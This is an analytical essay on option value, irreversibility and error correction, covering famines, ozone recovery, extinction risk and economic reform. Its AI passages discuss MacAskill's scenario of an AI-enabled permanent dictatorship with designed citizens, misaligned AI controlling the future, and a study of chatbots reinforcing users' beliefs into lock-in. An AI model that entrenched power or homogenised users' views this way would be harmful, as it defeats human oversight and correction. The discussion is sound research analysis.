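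Sen's stronger claim, that democracies with a free press have no substantial famines, is more disputed. Much of the dispute concerns the Indian state of Bihar, where drought struck in 1966 and 1967. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, sets the Bihar famine against Sen's argument and notes that the argument depends partly on assumptions about what motivates people. Plümper and Neumayer (2007), in *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid*, challenge one such assumption. They argue that relief raises taxes or food prices for people who are not hungry, so if the hungry are a small enough minority, even an elected government may lose more support by helping them than by doing nothing.

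In Bihar, registered deaths exceeded the usual level by 1 per thousand people in 1966 and by 3.5 in 1967. In a population of about 50 million, that is roughly 50,000 extra deaths in the first year and 175,000 in the second, although demographers distrust the records. The central government at first refused to accept how serious the crisis was because it thought the state government incompetent, even though the Congress party ran both. The state government would not declare a famine before an election. It lost the election, and its successor made the declaration. Most of the grain that then reached Bihar was American aid rather than grain from other parts of India. Voters removed a government that had failed to act, much as Popper would have wished, but too late for many people.

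Plümper and Neumayer also analysed 130 developing countries from 1972 to 2000 and found that famine deaths occur in democracies but tend to be fewer than in autocracies. This supports a weaker version of Sen's claim. Whether Bihar refutes the original depends on whether its death toll counts as "substantial".

Malawi is a different kind of exception. *The Malawi 2002 Famine* (Rubin 2008) reports that famine came despite pluralistic institutions, a free press and strong government attention to food security. Rubin attributes it to worsening relations with foreign donors at a time when a weak government depended on them. If Rubin is right, Malawi resembled Holm more than Veld, because its people could see the problem but its government lacked the means to solve it. A free press can make a government use the options it has, which does not help if the government has no way to obtain grain.

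Sen himself calls famine the easiest case to analyse. Hunger shows within months, and everyone agrees it is bad. Newspapers have much less to report about a pesticide that takes thirty years to harm people. Sen adds that people hardly miss the protection of democracy while things are going well. Veld's neighbours, for example, could admire its full treasury for ten years before anyone had reason to ask what had happened to its chemist.

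### The ruler who never meets an opponent

Even Mao faced some pressure, since the villages where people were dying were also his party's main base of support. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill considers a hypothetical dictator without that pressure, who rules the world with the help of advanced AI. The dictator would still have many possible futures to choose from, and he might give up power later or reflect at length on what is valuable. MacAskill thinks such reflection would be less likely than in an open society, because moral progress often depends on debate in which people have to justify their views to opponents. Nobody could make the dictator do this, and he could avoid opposing views entirely if he wanted to.

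Rival states, rebellions, natural disasters, new inventions and their own deaths have kept past dictators from stopping change. MacAskill argues that technology could remove each of these limits. He imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s and staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, the regime could last indefinitely. It would have an empire's resources, and its officials would all agree with Stalin about how to use them, so none would object.

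None of this technology exists, and MacAskill says he is not confident that these events will occur. His argument about debate is easier to assess because it also applies to lesser concentrations of power. A company's founder or a long-serving president may also hear only from people who depend on his favour. The Indian results support the idea that rulers respond better when others can judge them. But they concern food relief, where the politicians presumably knew what voters wanted. Grain statistics cannot show whether debate improves a ruler's values as well as his diligence.

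### Citizens designed to approve

MacAskill thinks a future dictatorship would more likely have loyal citizens than the secretly hostile population usually found in stories about dictatorship, because it could design its citizens. He expects that most of the beings people create will be AI systems, whose preferences their makers can choose, and that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A government that knew its citizens would never rebel would not need to watch or control them.

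Such a country could keep every error-correcting institution named so far. It could hold honest elections, which the ruler would win, and let newspapers print criticism, though nobody would want to write any. It would pass Popper's test for democracy because citizens could dismiss their government without bloodshed, even though they would never want to. An inspector who looked only for censorship and political prisoners would find nothing wrong.

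The same thing could happen without a dictator. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances mainly because older scientists die and a new generation replaces them. Moral progress may also depend on new generations, which would need to grow up without others having too much control over their moral views. A society that could choose those views would be tempted to choose its own. People might also make their own views impossible to change. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who makes his faith so certain that no evidence could shake it, and expects ordinary people to face social pressure to prove their loyalty in similar ways.

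Every society shapes its children, and most hope their children will share their values. Ordinary upbringing differs from the designed case because it usually leaves people able to change their minds when they meet a good objection, even if few do. If Deutsch is right about prehistoric societies, upbringing alone may once have come close to the designed case. His inference is the nearest thing to historical evidence for this mechanism.

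A society can be wrong about facts even if all its citizens approve of what it does. If Veld raised a generation to be proud of its pesticide, the water would still make them ill. Whether a society can be wrong about values despite universal approval depends on whether approval can make a way of life good. Those who think it can will see no mistake in a society whose members were designed to like it, while those who think people can be wrong about what is good will worry about it more than about an ordinary tyranny, where people at least know that they object.

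### When everyone comes to think alike

A society can have free newspapers, attentive ministers and undesigned citizens and still miss a mistake that everyone shares. Newspapers can publish a criticism, and ministers can respond to it, only after somebody has seen things differently. Suppose every chemist in Veld had studied under the same professor and used his test, which cannot detect the pesticide. They would publish freely, but every reading would show no pesticide.

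*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies whether AI chatbots could reduce this variety. Large language models learn from what people write and what users prefer, then influence what people think, and the next models learn from the result. Qiu and colleagues suspect that this loop returns people's beliefs to them with apparent authority and strengthens those beliefs each time. They examined the idea with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations.

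In the model, one AI adviser and N − 1 human users try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each makes a new, imperfect measurement in every round. The adviser combines everyone's current opinions and announces the result, and each user then combines the announcement with their own measurements. The adviser gives each user's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the adviser's opinion a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means treating the other's opinion as equally reliable as one's own. The users' one error is to treat the announcement as independent evidence when it already contains their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

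The outcome depends on a single product:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

The users eventually reach the truth if the number of users multiplied by both weights is 1 or less. If the product is greater than 1, they become more and more confident of a false answer. With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25 and they find the truth. With both weights at 0.2, it is 4 and they do not. Above the threshold, confidence from repeated counting grows exponentially, while each round of new measurements adds only a fixed amount, so good evidence soon makes no difference even though it keeps arriving.

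A more general theorem in the paper covers any group whose members trust one another too much in this way, with or without an AI. A closed circle of experts who cite each other could therefore go wrong for the same reason. Qiu and colleagues caution that a large population does not automatically cross the threshold, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. Users in the model also never check whether the adviser is repeating them, though real people sometimes do.

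For the simulation, the researchers replaced the users with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, and gave them opinions on four political and social topics from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. Another copy played an expert authority but only summarised what the others believed. In the example they describe most fully, opinions began divided and were almost identical after 200 rounds. On all four topics, the group ended near one extreme of the scale. The researchers told the agents how far to trust the authority, and the agents received no new evidence about the topics. The simulation therefore shows one way such a loop could work, but provides little evidence of how often it happens among people.

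Only the conversation records involve real users. WildChat contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in the users' messages, arranged them in a tree of related ideas and measured their variety by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. They focused mainly on concepts connected with morality, politics or religion. The variety of these concepts fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

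They also looked for sudden changes in the trend when a new version of a model replaced an old one. Other influences usually change gradually, so a sharp bend on the date of the switch would suggest that the new version caused it. The trend in their main measure bent downwards at all three switches they had data for. Other measures mostly showed the same, though less clearly for one of the versions. They then followed the most active 1% of users individually. All six measures pointed towards less variety after an update, but only two results were statistically significant.

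Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. Their data also record what people typed to a chatbot, which may differ from what they believe, and the models are several generations old. Even with perfect data, a count of opinions could not show whether new evidence can still change people's minds. Opinions also converge when a society corrects a mistake, because people abandon the view that criticism has refuted. In the mathematical model, users end up agreeing whether they are above or below the threshold, but new evidence can still change their minds on only one side of it.

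### Was the option ever available?

One could object that Veld never really had the option to ban its pesticide. If anyone who proposed a ban would lose her job, and the minister would never read the proposal, a ban was no more available to Veld than a second river is to Holm. On this view, all four mechanisms destroy options, and people who advise keeping options open have already warned against them.

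The objection is largely right about the people under a government. An option always belongs to somebody. In 1959 the Chinese leadership could have released grain from the reserves, but villagers could not take it. The state had banned private grain stores and prevented peasants from moving elsewhere. Veld's chemist, likewise, can no longer publish her readings and keep her post. Anyone listing a society's options should therefore record who has each one, because a government may have many options while everyone else has very few.

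An option nobody will use has little practical value. In the earlier example, a society that ignored every warning gained nothing by waiting. Someone who only wanted to predict what Veld would do next year could ignore the ban.

An option can be useless in this way and still exist. One way to check whether it exists is to ask what would happen if the people with power tried to use it. When China's leaders finally sent grain to the countryside, the famine ended. But if Holm's government decided to farm its flooded valley, nothing would grow there. MacAskill makes a similar distinction when he describes rulers who could change their society but won't.

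Without this distinction, a course of action would count as an option only when someone was likely to take it. The Chinese leadership would then have had no option of collecting less grain in the autumn of 1959, because it was not going to believe Peng. Its refusal to listen would excuse it, and the more stubborn a government was, the less it could be blamed for. Mistakes that nobody had noticed yet would also count as lost options, because people are unlikely to fix a problem they do not know about. Advice to keep options open would then include advice to notice every mistake, but not how to notice them. The word "option" would also become useless for calculating quasi-option value, because a planner who learned nothing would start with fewer choices than one who learned.

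Designed citizens are the hardest case for the narrower meaning. It is odd to ask what would happen if they tried to stop the spraying, because their makers have ensured that they can never want to. The pumps still have an off switch that anyone could reach. But if nobody is left who could want to press it, or who could redesign the citizens so that they could want to, it seems fair to say that the makers closed the option for good. In that case, designing the citizens was an irreversible decision as well as an attack on error correction, and the objection succeeds. It fails for MacAskill's dictator, who could still change his mind if an argument reached him, and for the Chinese leadership, which eventually did change its policy.

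Options that survive suppression may not last long. By the time the Chinese government responded in 1960, hungry farmers had eaten their seed grain and some of the next crop while it was still green, and many were too weak to work the fields. Production fell again that year despite the new measures. A year earlier, the government could have saved many people just by collecting less grain, but by 1960 it also had to find seed and wait for the farmers to recover.

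A mistake about values may not use up any resources. A rich country could treat some of its people cruelly for centuries without running short of grain, so no shortage would force its government to reconsider. MacAskill expects future rulers to face fewer shocks of other kinds too, once forecasting has improved and inventors have made most of the possible discoveries. If he is right, a society could keep its wealth and nearly all its options for a very long time and still not correct a moral mistake that it could correct at any time.

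## What use is noticing a mistake that cannot be undone?

A country that treats some of its people cruelly can stop as soon as it recognises the mistake, but Holm can't get its valley back, however well its people argue about the dam. After an irreversible commitment, even a perfect judgement can't change that decision, so the case for keeping options open is strongest where a mistake might be permanent. Two environmental histories from the same decades show how much it matters whether people can still fix a problem when they discover it.

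### The ozone layer and a frog

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer and damage crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into this layer and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The World Meteorological Organization, a United Nations agency, issued its first global statement on the risk in 1975 (WMO, 2025). In 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, a framework for joint research and action, and scientists first described the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty restricting CFCs, and every country eventually ratified it.

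Nobody could remove the gases from the atmosphere, but governments could still end the damage by ending the emissions, because the gases break down over decades, sunlight keeps producing new ozone, and manufacturers found substitutes. Techno-Science's *Das Ozonloch wird größer* (2026) reports that chlorine from these gases in the upper atmosphere over Antarctica has fallen by about a third from its peak, and that ozone there could return to its pre-1980 state in the 2070s. The recovery is uneven. According to NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA and NASA scientists blamed unusual weather, and estimated that the hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the gases had still been at their peak level from 2000.

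The remedy contained its own mistake, an exemption for chemicals that factories use as raw material for other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, trace the exemption to an assumption that only 0.5% of these chemicals would escape. According to Down To Earth's summary of the study, *Repair delayed* (2026), about 3.6% now escapes, and factories used 163% more of the chemicals in 2024 than in 2000. At current rates, the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions and the tropics by about seven years. Governments learned this almost four decades after signing the treaty, and they can still act on it.

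The next mistake may be harder to notice. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a World Meteorological Organization warning that scientists are losing the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery. According to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, governments met in November 2026 and discussed new monitoring stations for poorly covered regions, but could not agree on how to run them.

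The southern gastric-brooding frog lived in mountain streams in Queensland, Australia. Biologists described the species in 1973. The female swallowed her fertilised eggs and raised the young in her stomach, which stopped producing acid until she released them through her mouth. Researchers hoped that whatever switched off the acid might help people with stomach ulcers. Nobody has found the frog in the wild since 1981, and the last captive one died in 1983. The most likely cause of its disappearance is a skin fungus that infects amphibians, and scientists identified the fungus only in 1998. An Australian team later put nuclei from the frog's frozen tissue into the eggs of a related frog, but the embryos died within days.

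In Fisher and Hanemann's model, a plant on wild land may turn out to be a medicine. The frog was a real example, and its loss ended the research that might have shown its value.

The comparison is imperfect because scientists had more than ten years to argue about CFCs before the treaty, whereas the first clear sign that the frog was in danger was that nobody could find it. Better monitoring might have saved the species, so error correction failed too. But after the last frog died, no improvement in monitoring or criticism could have brought the species back.

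Discovering the fungus was still useful. Biologists can now watch for it elsewhere, and zoos can keep threatened amphibians in quarantine. People who notice a mistake they can't undo can at least avoid repeating it, if they still face similar decisions.

### If nobody is left to learn

Holm's dam cannot be undone, but the hydrologists who criticise it can warn other islands against building one. Human extinction would remove that use of noticing a mistake as well, because every step of correction needs people. If a badly designed experiment killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the accident.

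People who want to keep options open and people who follow Deutsch's rule therefore have the same reason to fear extinction, which would end every human choice and every means of correcting mistakes. Survival alone doesn't guarantee that people will correct their mistakes.

Some people nevertheless doubt that preventing extinction is good, because they fear that humanity's descendants will settle other planets and create more suffering than happiness. According to the *option-value argument*, they still have a reason to prevent extinction, because it is irreversible, while survival leaves the decision about settling space to later people. Those people will probably know more about ethics and about the facts, so they can make a better decision. If they conclude that settling space would do more harm than good, they can stay at home.

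Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, examine this argument and conclude that the option value is small. To use the option well, later people would need better knowledge and fairly unselfish values, but people with those qualities would probably settle space humanely if they settled it at all. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the possible harm to come from futures controlled by malicious or indifferent agents, such as an AI system with aims unlike ours, who would make worse decisions than people today.

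A later EA Forum post, *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, takes the objection further in discussing *s-risks*, the risks of suffering on an enormous scale. It argues that people in a terrible future are very unlikely to have both the wish and the ability to stop, since otherwise "why would these worlds be so dystopian?" The post quotes Lukas Gloor, who writes about how to prevent suffering and makes a similar point about leaving moral philosophy to our descendants. If careful and unselfish people control the future, they will already have prevented most of the outcomes he fears, so leaving the decision to them is least useful in the cases that worry him most.

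### Testing the argument and the reply

The disagreement is about the response probability, which the earlier example treated as a single fixed number. Suppose survival is equally likely to lead to a future worth +100 or one worth −80, while extinction and a later decision to stop are both worth 0. Let r be the probability that people in the bad future would stop. Survival is then worth 50 − 40(1 − r) on average. If the two futures were worth +80 and −100, it would be worth 40 − 50(1 − r).

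| Probability of stopping in a bad future (r) | Value of survival, futures worth +100 or −80 | Value of survival, futures worth +80 or −100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 18 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 12 | −7.5 |
| 0 | 10 | −10 |

These numbers are invented, but they show what the reply gets right. Only the response probability in the bad future matters. Suppose people would be willing and able to stop in half of all possible futures, but every one of those futures is good. Someone who applied the average of 0.5 to the bad future would calculate an option value of 20 in the middle column (0.5 × 0.5 × 80). The true value would be zero, because nobody would stop in the futures where stopping would help. Defenders of the option-value argument make this mistake if they count on wise descendants to rescue a bad future, because such descendants would never have created it.

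The reply is weaker if a future can become terrible through an honest mistake. Well-meaning people might create billions of beings without realising that these beings could suffer, and might stop if somebody proved it to them. If one bad future in five were like this, and people always stopped in those cases, r would be 0.2. This would raise the expected value of survival in the right-hand column from −10 to 0. Brauner and Grosse-Holz judge that malice and indifference account for more of the danger than mistakes do. That is plausible, but nobody has data on it.

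History offers some evidence that people who caused a disaster may also end it. China's leaders eventually sent grain to the starving villages, though they had selfish reasons to, since their party depended on the villages' support. Rulers whose victims have no power over them would lack such reasons, so the famine gives only limited reassurance that they would act the same way.

The reply also tests the option-value argument on the hardest case, a decision to shut down civilisation. People who would never agree to that might still ban one cruel practice or free one group of victims. In the table, a bad future either stays bad or ends, so the figures leave out whatever survivors could gain by reforming it. Survival is therefore worth somewhat more than the table indicates, if anyone with power wants reform.

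Other considerations favour the reply. The forest model, in which learning never makes an option worth less, assumes that whoever holds the option later shares the aims of the person who kept it open. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that the option-value argument works best when the options are one's own. Humanity may want things that the commenter finds horrifying, such as harsh punishment of outsiders, and may use its extra options to get them. Anthony DiGiovanni, in a guide that the forum post also quotes, adds that distance could also be an obstacle. If people begin to settle space before they have reflected together, their settlements could be too far apart to coordinate, and no single group could stop the others.

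Gloor accepts that option value makes reducing extinction risk considerably more important, though not overwhelmingly so. Even careful people would have some risks of suffering left to reduce, and they might discover considerations nobody has thought of yet. But he rejects a stronger claim about moral uncertainty. Some people argue that anyone who gives even a small probability to moral views on which the good in a large future matters greatly should make preventing extinction a top priority. The objection succeeds against that claim because it identifies the condition the option's value depends on and gives good reasons to expect that condition to fail in many of the worst cases.

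Brauner and Grosse-Holz still conclude that preventing extinction is good on balance, mainly because later people will probably care about many of the same things we do and are very unlikely to value exactly what we find bad. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future*, adds that efforts to prevent extinction also prevent lesser catastrophes, which he expects would leave survivors with a worse long-term future. The forum post recommends some effort to improve the future that survivors would have, and says that nobody should consider raising the risk of extinction. For someone who relies on option value, that effort would include protecting the criticism and institutions that make later people more likely to use their options well.

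### Options for people who make no mistakes

Options may also have value that doesn't depend on anyone correcting an error. Suppose Holm had an adviser who always knew which occupation would suit each islander best, and the islanders always agreed with her. If the government then passed a law that barred each islander from every other occupation, nobody would lose a job they were going to take, but many people would still object to the law.

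The political philosopher Ian Carter argues in *The independent value of freedom* (1995) that freedom has value apart from the value of the particular things a person is free to do, and apart from any other consequence. Philosophers call this the *non-specific value* of freedom, as opposed to the specific value of being free to, say, practise a religion or cross a street. On Carter's view, this is why the islanders have lost something even though they will do the same work as before.

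*The importance of liberty is not in its value* rejects this, arguing that freedom matters because some actions are valuable only if people do them freely. For instance, an islander who nurses the sick by choice may be doing something more valuable than one who is forced to by law. On this account, freedom makes that extra value possible but adds no value of its own.

Both views can condemn the law, so the example can't decide between them. A worthless option is a better test. If the government fenced off a bare rock that nobody had any reason to visit, Carter would have to count a small loss, while his critic would count none. Few people would miss the rock, which favours the critic. Carter could answer that a small loss is easy to overlook. Someone who regrets the fence may suspect that people will one day find a use for the rock, but that repeats the argument from learning. Carter needs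 a reason that would still hold if everyone already knew the rock was useless.

Some philosophers defend freedom on the grounds that we should respect other people as capable of choosing their own purposes, even when we could choose better for them. On this view, a generation that closed off its grandchildren's choices might wrong them even if it had correctly guessed what they would want.

All these arguments concern the freedom of individuals, and a government can gain options while its citizens lose them. Carter's argument therefore supports protecting individuals' choices much more than it supports keeping a state's policy options open.

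A simpler reason to keep options open is that people want different things, and this holds even if Carter is wrong. Suppose 100 families on Holm each have a small fenced plot. Sixty want to grow vegetables and forty want to keep goats. They all understand the soil, and learning more wouldn't change what any of them wants. If the law requires vegetables, 60 families get what they want, and if it allows both, all 100 do. The quasi-option value is zero because nobody has anything to learn, yet allowing both uses serves 40 more families. The same applies over time, since their grandchildren might prefer goats without being any wiser.

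This reasoning works only while the uses are compatible. If Holm had one undivided field and the goats would eat the vegetables, one group would have to give way, and wanting to keep options open would not help the islanders choose which. They could decide by vote, and their grandchildren could reverse the decision, provided nobody had paved the field.

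## Can an irreversible step be the only way to learn?

Sometimes people can find out whether to pave a field only by paving part of it. This is *dependent learning*, which the examples so far have left out. Suppose Holm's engineers suspect there is fresh water deep under the island's last good pasture. Surface surveys can't confirm this, and a test well would let in salt that would permanently ruin a tenth of the pasture. If the islanders wait ten years, they will still have all their options but know no more about the water than they do today.

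### When waiting teaches nothing

Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, and Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, independently reached the same conclusion about a planner who can learn the effects of developing land only by developing it. He should develop at least a small part now, because leaving all of it alone will give him no better information.

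Freeman assumed that any development, however slight, reveals the whole truth. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, explain that on this assumption the planner should either develop everything at once or develop the smallest amount he can, and should never preserve the whole area.

Fisher and Hanemann accepted, in their reply to Freeman, that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development. They argued that how much this matters in practice is an empirical question, which depends on whether development is the only source of the information and how much development it takes. For oil off the California coast, development probably is the only source, since a company has to drill exploratory wells to learn whether a formation holds enough oil to sell. But they thought such cases were unusual among the decisions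 to which economists had applied quasi-option value. In those decisions, the main uncertainty was usually about the damage to nature or the value of what would be lost, which researchers can typically study without any development.

A small step is enough if the first well reveals nearly everything, but small steps often teach less. In Attanasi and Montesano's example of a forest, felling a few trees reveals little about whether a species will die out. Felling a larger area reveals more, but the species may be gone by the time the answer is clear.

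### One tenth of the plan

In the earlier example, a plan was worth either +100 or −80, with equal chance, and an inquiry reached a verdict while the society waited. To adapt the example to dependent learning, suppose that no inquiry is possible, but irreversibly carrying out one tenth of the plan reveals which value is correct, with the same loss of 5 from delay. Committing to the whole plan now is still worth 10. Waiting is worth only 5, because the society loses 5 to the delay and then faces the same gamble.

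If the society runs the trial and acts on the result, it gains 100 by completing a good plan and loses 8 (a tenth of 80) before stopping a bad one. The trial is worth 41 on average (0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 8 − 5). Waiting is the worst of the three choices, even though it keeps every option open.

The figure of 41 assumes that the society always stops after a bad result. If it does so only with response probability c, and otherwise finishes the plan, then heeding the result saves the remaining 72 in the half of cases where the plan is bad, so

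value of the trial = 5 + 36c

A society that never stops the plan after a bad result gets 5 from the trial, the same as from waiting, because it completes the plan even after learning that it is bad. The trial beats immediate commitment only if the society heeds more than about 14% of bad results. In Veld, 5% of warnings reach the government, so it would get 6.8 from the trial and do better to commit at once.

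The trial's value also depends on its size. If the society has to carry out a share f of the plan to learn the truth, the trial is worth 5 + 40c(1 − f).

| Share carried out in the trial | Every bad result heeded (c = 1) | Half heeded (c = 0.5) | One in twenty heeded (c = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 41 | 23 | 6.8 |
| Half | 25 | 15 | 6 |
| Nine tenths | 9 | 7 | 5.2 |

Any figure below 10 means the trial is worse than committing at once. A trial that carries out nine tenths of the plan falls below 10 even in a society that always acts on the results, because stopping at that point saves too little to make up for the delay.

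A chance to learn by developing can even lead people to preserve more. Attanasi and Montesano's (2011) *The Value of Endogenous above Exogenous Information in Irreversible Environmental Decisions* studies a planner who may learn from outside research, and whose chance of learning also rises with the area he develops. For some combinations of costs and benefits, he develops less land now than he would if research were his only source. The amount of land this saves increases with the chance that outside research will provide an answer. The paper mentions shale gas as a possible application, because extraction reveals more about both the supply of gas and the damage from drilling, and researchers can also study both without extraction. The one-tenth trial has a similar effect. If the society couldn't run the trial, its best choice would be to carry out the whole plan immediately. Because it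 can, it starts with a tenth, and half the time it never does the rest.

### When does learning favour flexibility?

Even if information arrives without anyone acting to get it, people who expect to learn more do not always keep more options open. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) compares decision-makers who start equally uncertain but expect to learn different amounts before their second choice.

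In one of his models, a planner can turn farmland into highways but can't turn highways back into farmland. Suppose one more acre will turn out to be worth either 10 more as farmland than as highway or 10 less, with equal chance. Compared with paving it now, leaving the acre as farmland is worth 0 on average if the planner will learn nothing, and 5 if he will learn which is true, because he can still pave it if highway turns out to be worth more. The more he expects to learn, the more unpaved land is worth to him and the less he paves now.

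Epstein's condition generalises this reasoning. It concerns how the future value of a little more of the first choice, such as an extra unpaved acre, depends on people's later beliefs. If firmer beliefs in either direction raise the average value of the extra acre, people who expect to learn more will keep more acres. This requires the value to be a *convex* function of their beliefs, one whose graph is straight or curves upwards. If the graph curves downwards, they will keep fewer.

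The condition may fail when the first choice also affects how much people can spend or produce later. Saving is the flexible choice because money can't be unspent. Someone who expects to learn more about investments has a reason to save, because she will use the money better. But she also expects to be better off, which is a reason to spend more today. In Epstein's model, she spends more today if she is sufficiently averse to risk. Likewise, a firm that orders machines now and hires workers later may order more machines or fewer when it expects to learn more about prices, depending on how easily workers can replace machines. Narain and colleagues dispute that the firm is an exception. They argue that economists have defined flexibility too narrowly, and that the most flexible first choice can vary with a firm's circumstances.

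Expecting to learn more over time reliably favours the flexible choice when people face an all-or-nothing decision, or when the first step affects the future only by limiting what they can do later. Epstein also assumed that people learn the same amount whatever they do first. If how much they learn depends on the first step, the flexible choice may give them no new information to act on.

### Economic reform in one step or several

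After 1989, the governments of Eastern Europe had to replace planned economies with markets. No country had done this on such a scale, so governments could predict only some of the results from research and had to learn much of the rest by reforming.

*The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995) models the choice between introducing reforms all at once, known as a *big bang*, and introducing them gradually. Nobody in the model knows how well the reforms will work for the country or who will gain and who will lose. Under a gradual programme, people see the results of the first step and can then continue or turn back. Early reversal is valuable because undoing one reform costs less than undoing the whole package.

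Being able to try part of a reform and stop if it fails can make people willing to start. Suppose a reform package would be worth +80 if it worked and −100 if it failed, with equal chance. Adopting it all at once would lose 10 on average, so voters would do better to keep the old system, which is worth 0. A first step that covers a tenth of the package, shows whether the package works and loses 5 through delay is worth 30, provided people stop after a bad result (0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 10 − 5). This example is much simpler than Dewatripont and Roland's model, but it illustrates their finding that gradual programmes may be easier to start. Their model also implies that a government should begin with reforms that create supporters for the next ones.

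Irreversibility is also useful in the model. Firms hesitate to build factories under new rules while they can gain by waiting to see what happens. Dewatripont and Roland find that gradual reform may give firms less reason to wait and so increase investment. In the version of their paper circulated in 1993, they add that a strong investment response may make reforms harder to reverse. Once a firm has built a factory that is profitable only under the new rules, its owners and workers have something to lose if the old rules return. People agree to the first step partly because they can still turn back, but the investment that follows makes turning back harder. This would protect both good and bad reforms against a passing loss of popularity.

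A government might therefore raise the cost of reversing a reform in order to protect it. *International Organizations and Structural Reforms*, a working paper on how outside organisations influence reform, warns that this is risky, because an overly ambitious reform can provoke a reversal anyway, and the costs may then outweigh the benefits. The paper suggests that international organisations also consider funding to help governments through shocks that could lead them to undo a reform.

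Other economists preferred the big bang, in which all reforms are introduced quickly and together. *Big Bang versus Gradualism* (Zhong, 2001), a review of the debate, concludes that this is the most efficient policy and is necessary for enforcing property rights. If reforms work only in combination, a first step may fail even though the whole package would have succeeded. People would then wrongly conclude from the trial that the plan was bad and abandon it.

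The transition from communism fits parts of both views. Poland freed most of its prices on 1 January 1990, so a government could evidently start with a very large step. Perhaps the old system was in such trouble that voters saw little to lose. In 1993 they returned the former communists to power, but the new government kept the market economy. Reversal may have become too difficult by then, or the reform may have been working, since the economy had begun to grow again. We can't tell from Poland's history alone which explanation is right. Poland's reform also wasn't a pure big bang, because the state took many years to sell its large firms.

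China, where the Communist Party stayed in power, fits the advice about sequence better. From the late 1970s it increasingly let farming households sell what they grew beyond a quota, well before it freed most industrial prices. Rural incomes rose, and many people gained a reason to support further reform. But the party did not have to win a vote for any of this, so we can't learn from China what voters will accept.

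In a 1998 comparison of post-communist countries, the political scientist Joel Hellman argued that much of the resistance to further reform came from the people who had gained most from its first stage. Some managers, for example, could buy oil at low controlled prices and sell it abroad at world prices, and they would have lost this income if the government had freed the remaining prices. Hellman also found that reform tended to go further where governments faced more electoral competition. That pattern supports Popper's view of elections, but many of the more competitive countries were also closer to Western Europe and hoped to join the European Union, which gave them other reasons to keep reforming.

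### Could people make the trial reversible?

People can often find a more reversible substitute for an irreversible step. For example, a town considering digging up a street can first close it to cars for a month. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* observes that reversibility is a matter of degree. Some effects fade once people stop causing them, others disappear only if people work to undo them, and a step that looked permanent may turn out to be fairly reversible.

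People should prefer a reversible trial when it teaches just as much. In the example, it would be worth 45, compared with 41 for the irreversible tenth. But a reversible trial may teach less, because people behave differently when they know an experiment will end. Few firms would build a factory under rules that lapse in six months, so a six-month trial reveals little about long-term investment.

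A society can use these formulas to decide how much accuracy to give up for reversibility. A reversible trial with signal accuracy q is worth 5 + c(90q − 50), the same as an inquiry. An irreversible trial of a tenth of the plan, which always reveals the truth, is worth 5 + 36c. The reversible trial is better only if its result is correct more than about 96% of the time. The response probability doesn't affect this threshold, because a society that ignores bad results wastes both kinds of trial equally. If the irreversible trial had to cover half the plan, the threshold would fall to about 78%. An irreversible trial is therefore easiest to justify when it is small and the reversible substitutes are inaccurate.

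### Can a trial prevent its own reversal?

As Hellman's early winners suggest, a trial can lower the response probability by giving some people an income that depends on the trial continuing. The British writer David Collingridge described a similar problem with technology, which is easy to change before people know its effects and hard to change afterwards.

If the test well employed only a few outsiders and Holm would heed nine bad results in ten, the trial would be worth 37.4. If the drilling company hires a fifth of the island and voters then heed only one bad result in ten, the value falls to 8.6. In that case the islanders would have done better to skip the trial and commit at once, even though the well's results are accurate in both cases.

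An expiry date can help, especially for a plan that looks like a bad bet. For the reform worth +80 or −100, if the programme continues after the trial unless someone stops it, the trial is better than doing nothing only if people act on more than a third of bad results. If the programme lapses unless people vote to continue it, nobody has to act on a bad result, and the trial is worth running if people act on more than a sixth of good ones. For the plan worth +100 or −80, the expiry date is a disadvantage unless people always respond, because losing a good plan through inaction is worse than keeping a bad one. An expiry date also fails if those who profit from the trial can get it renewed whatever the result.

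### What if there is no safe small trial?

Some plans can't be divided. Holm could not have learned much about its dam by building a tenth of it, because a tenth of a dam would not hold back the river. Others can be divided, but the small version behaves differently from the whole. A few goats might do a pasture no harm, while a hundred would strip it bare. Suppose the one-tenth trial is right only four times in five, and the society always follows the result. The trial's value falls from 41 to 24.8, because the society goes ahead with some bad plans and abandons some good ones.

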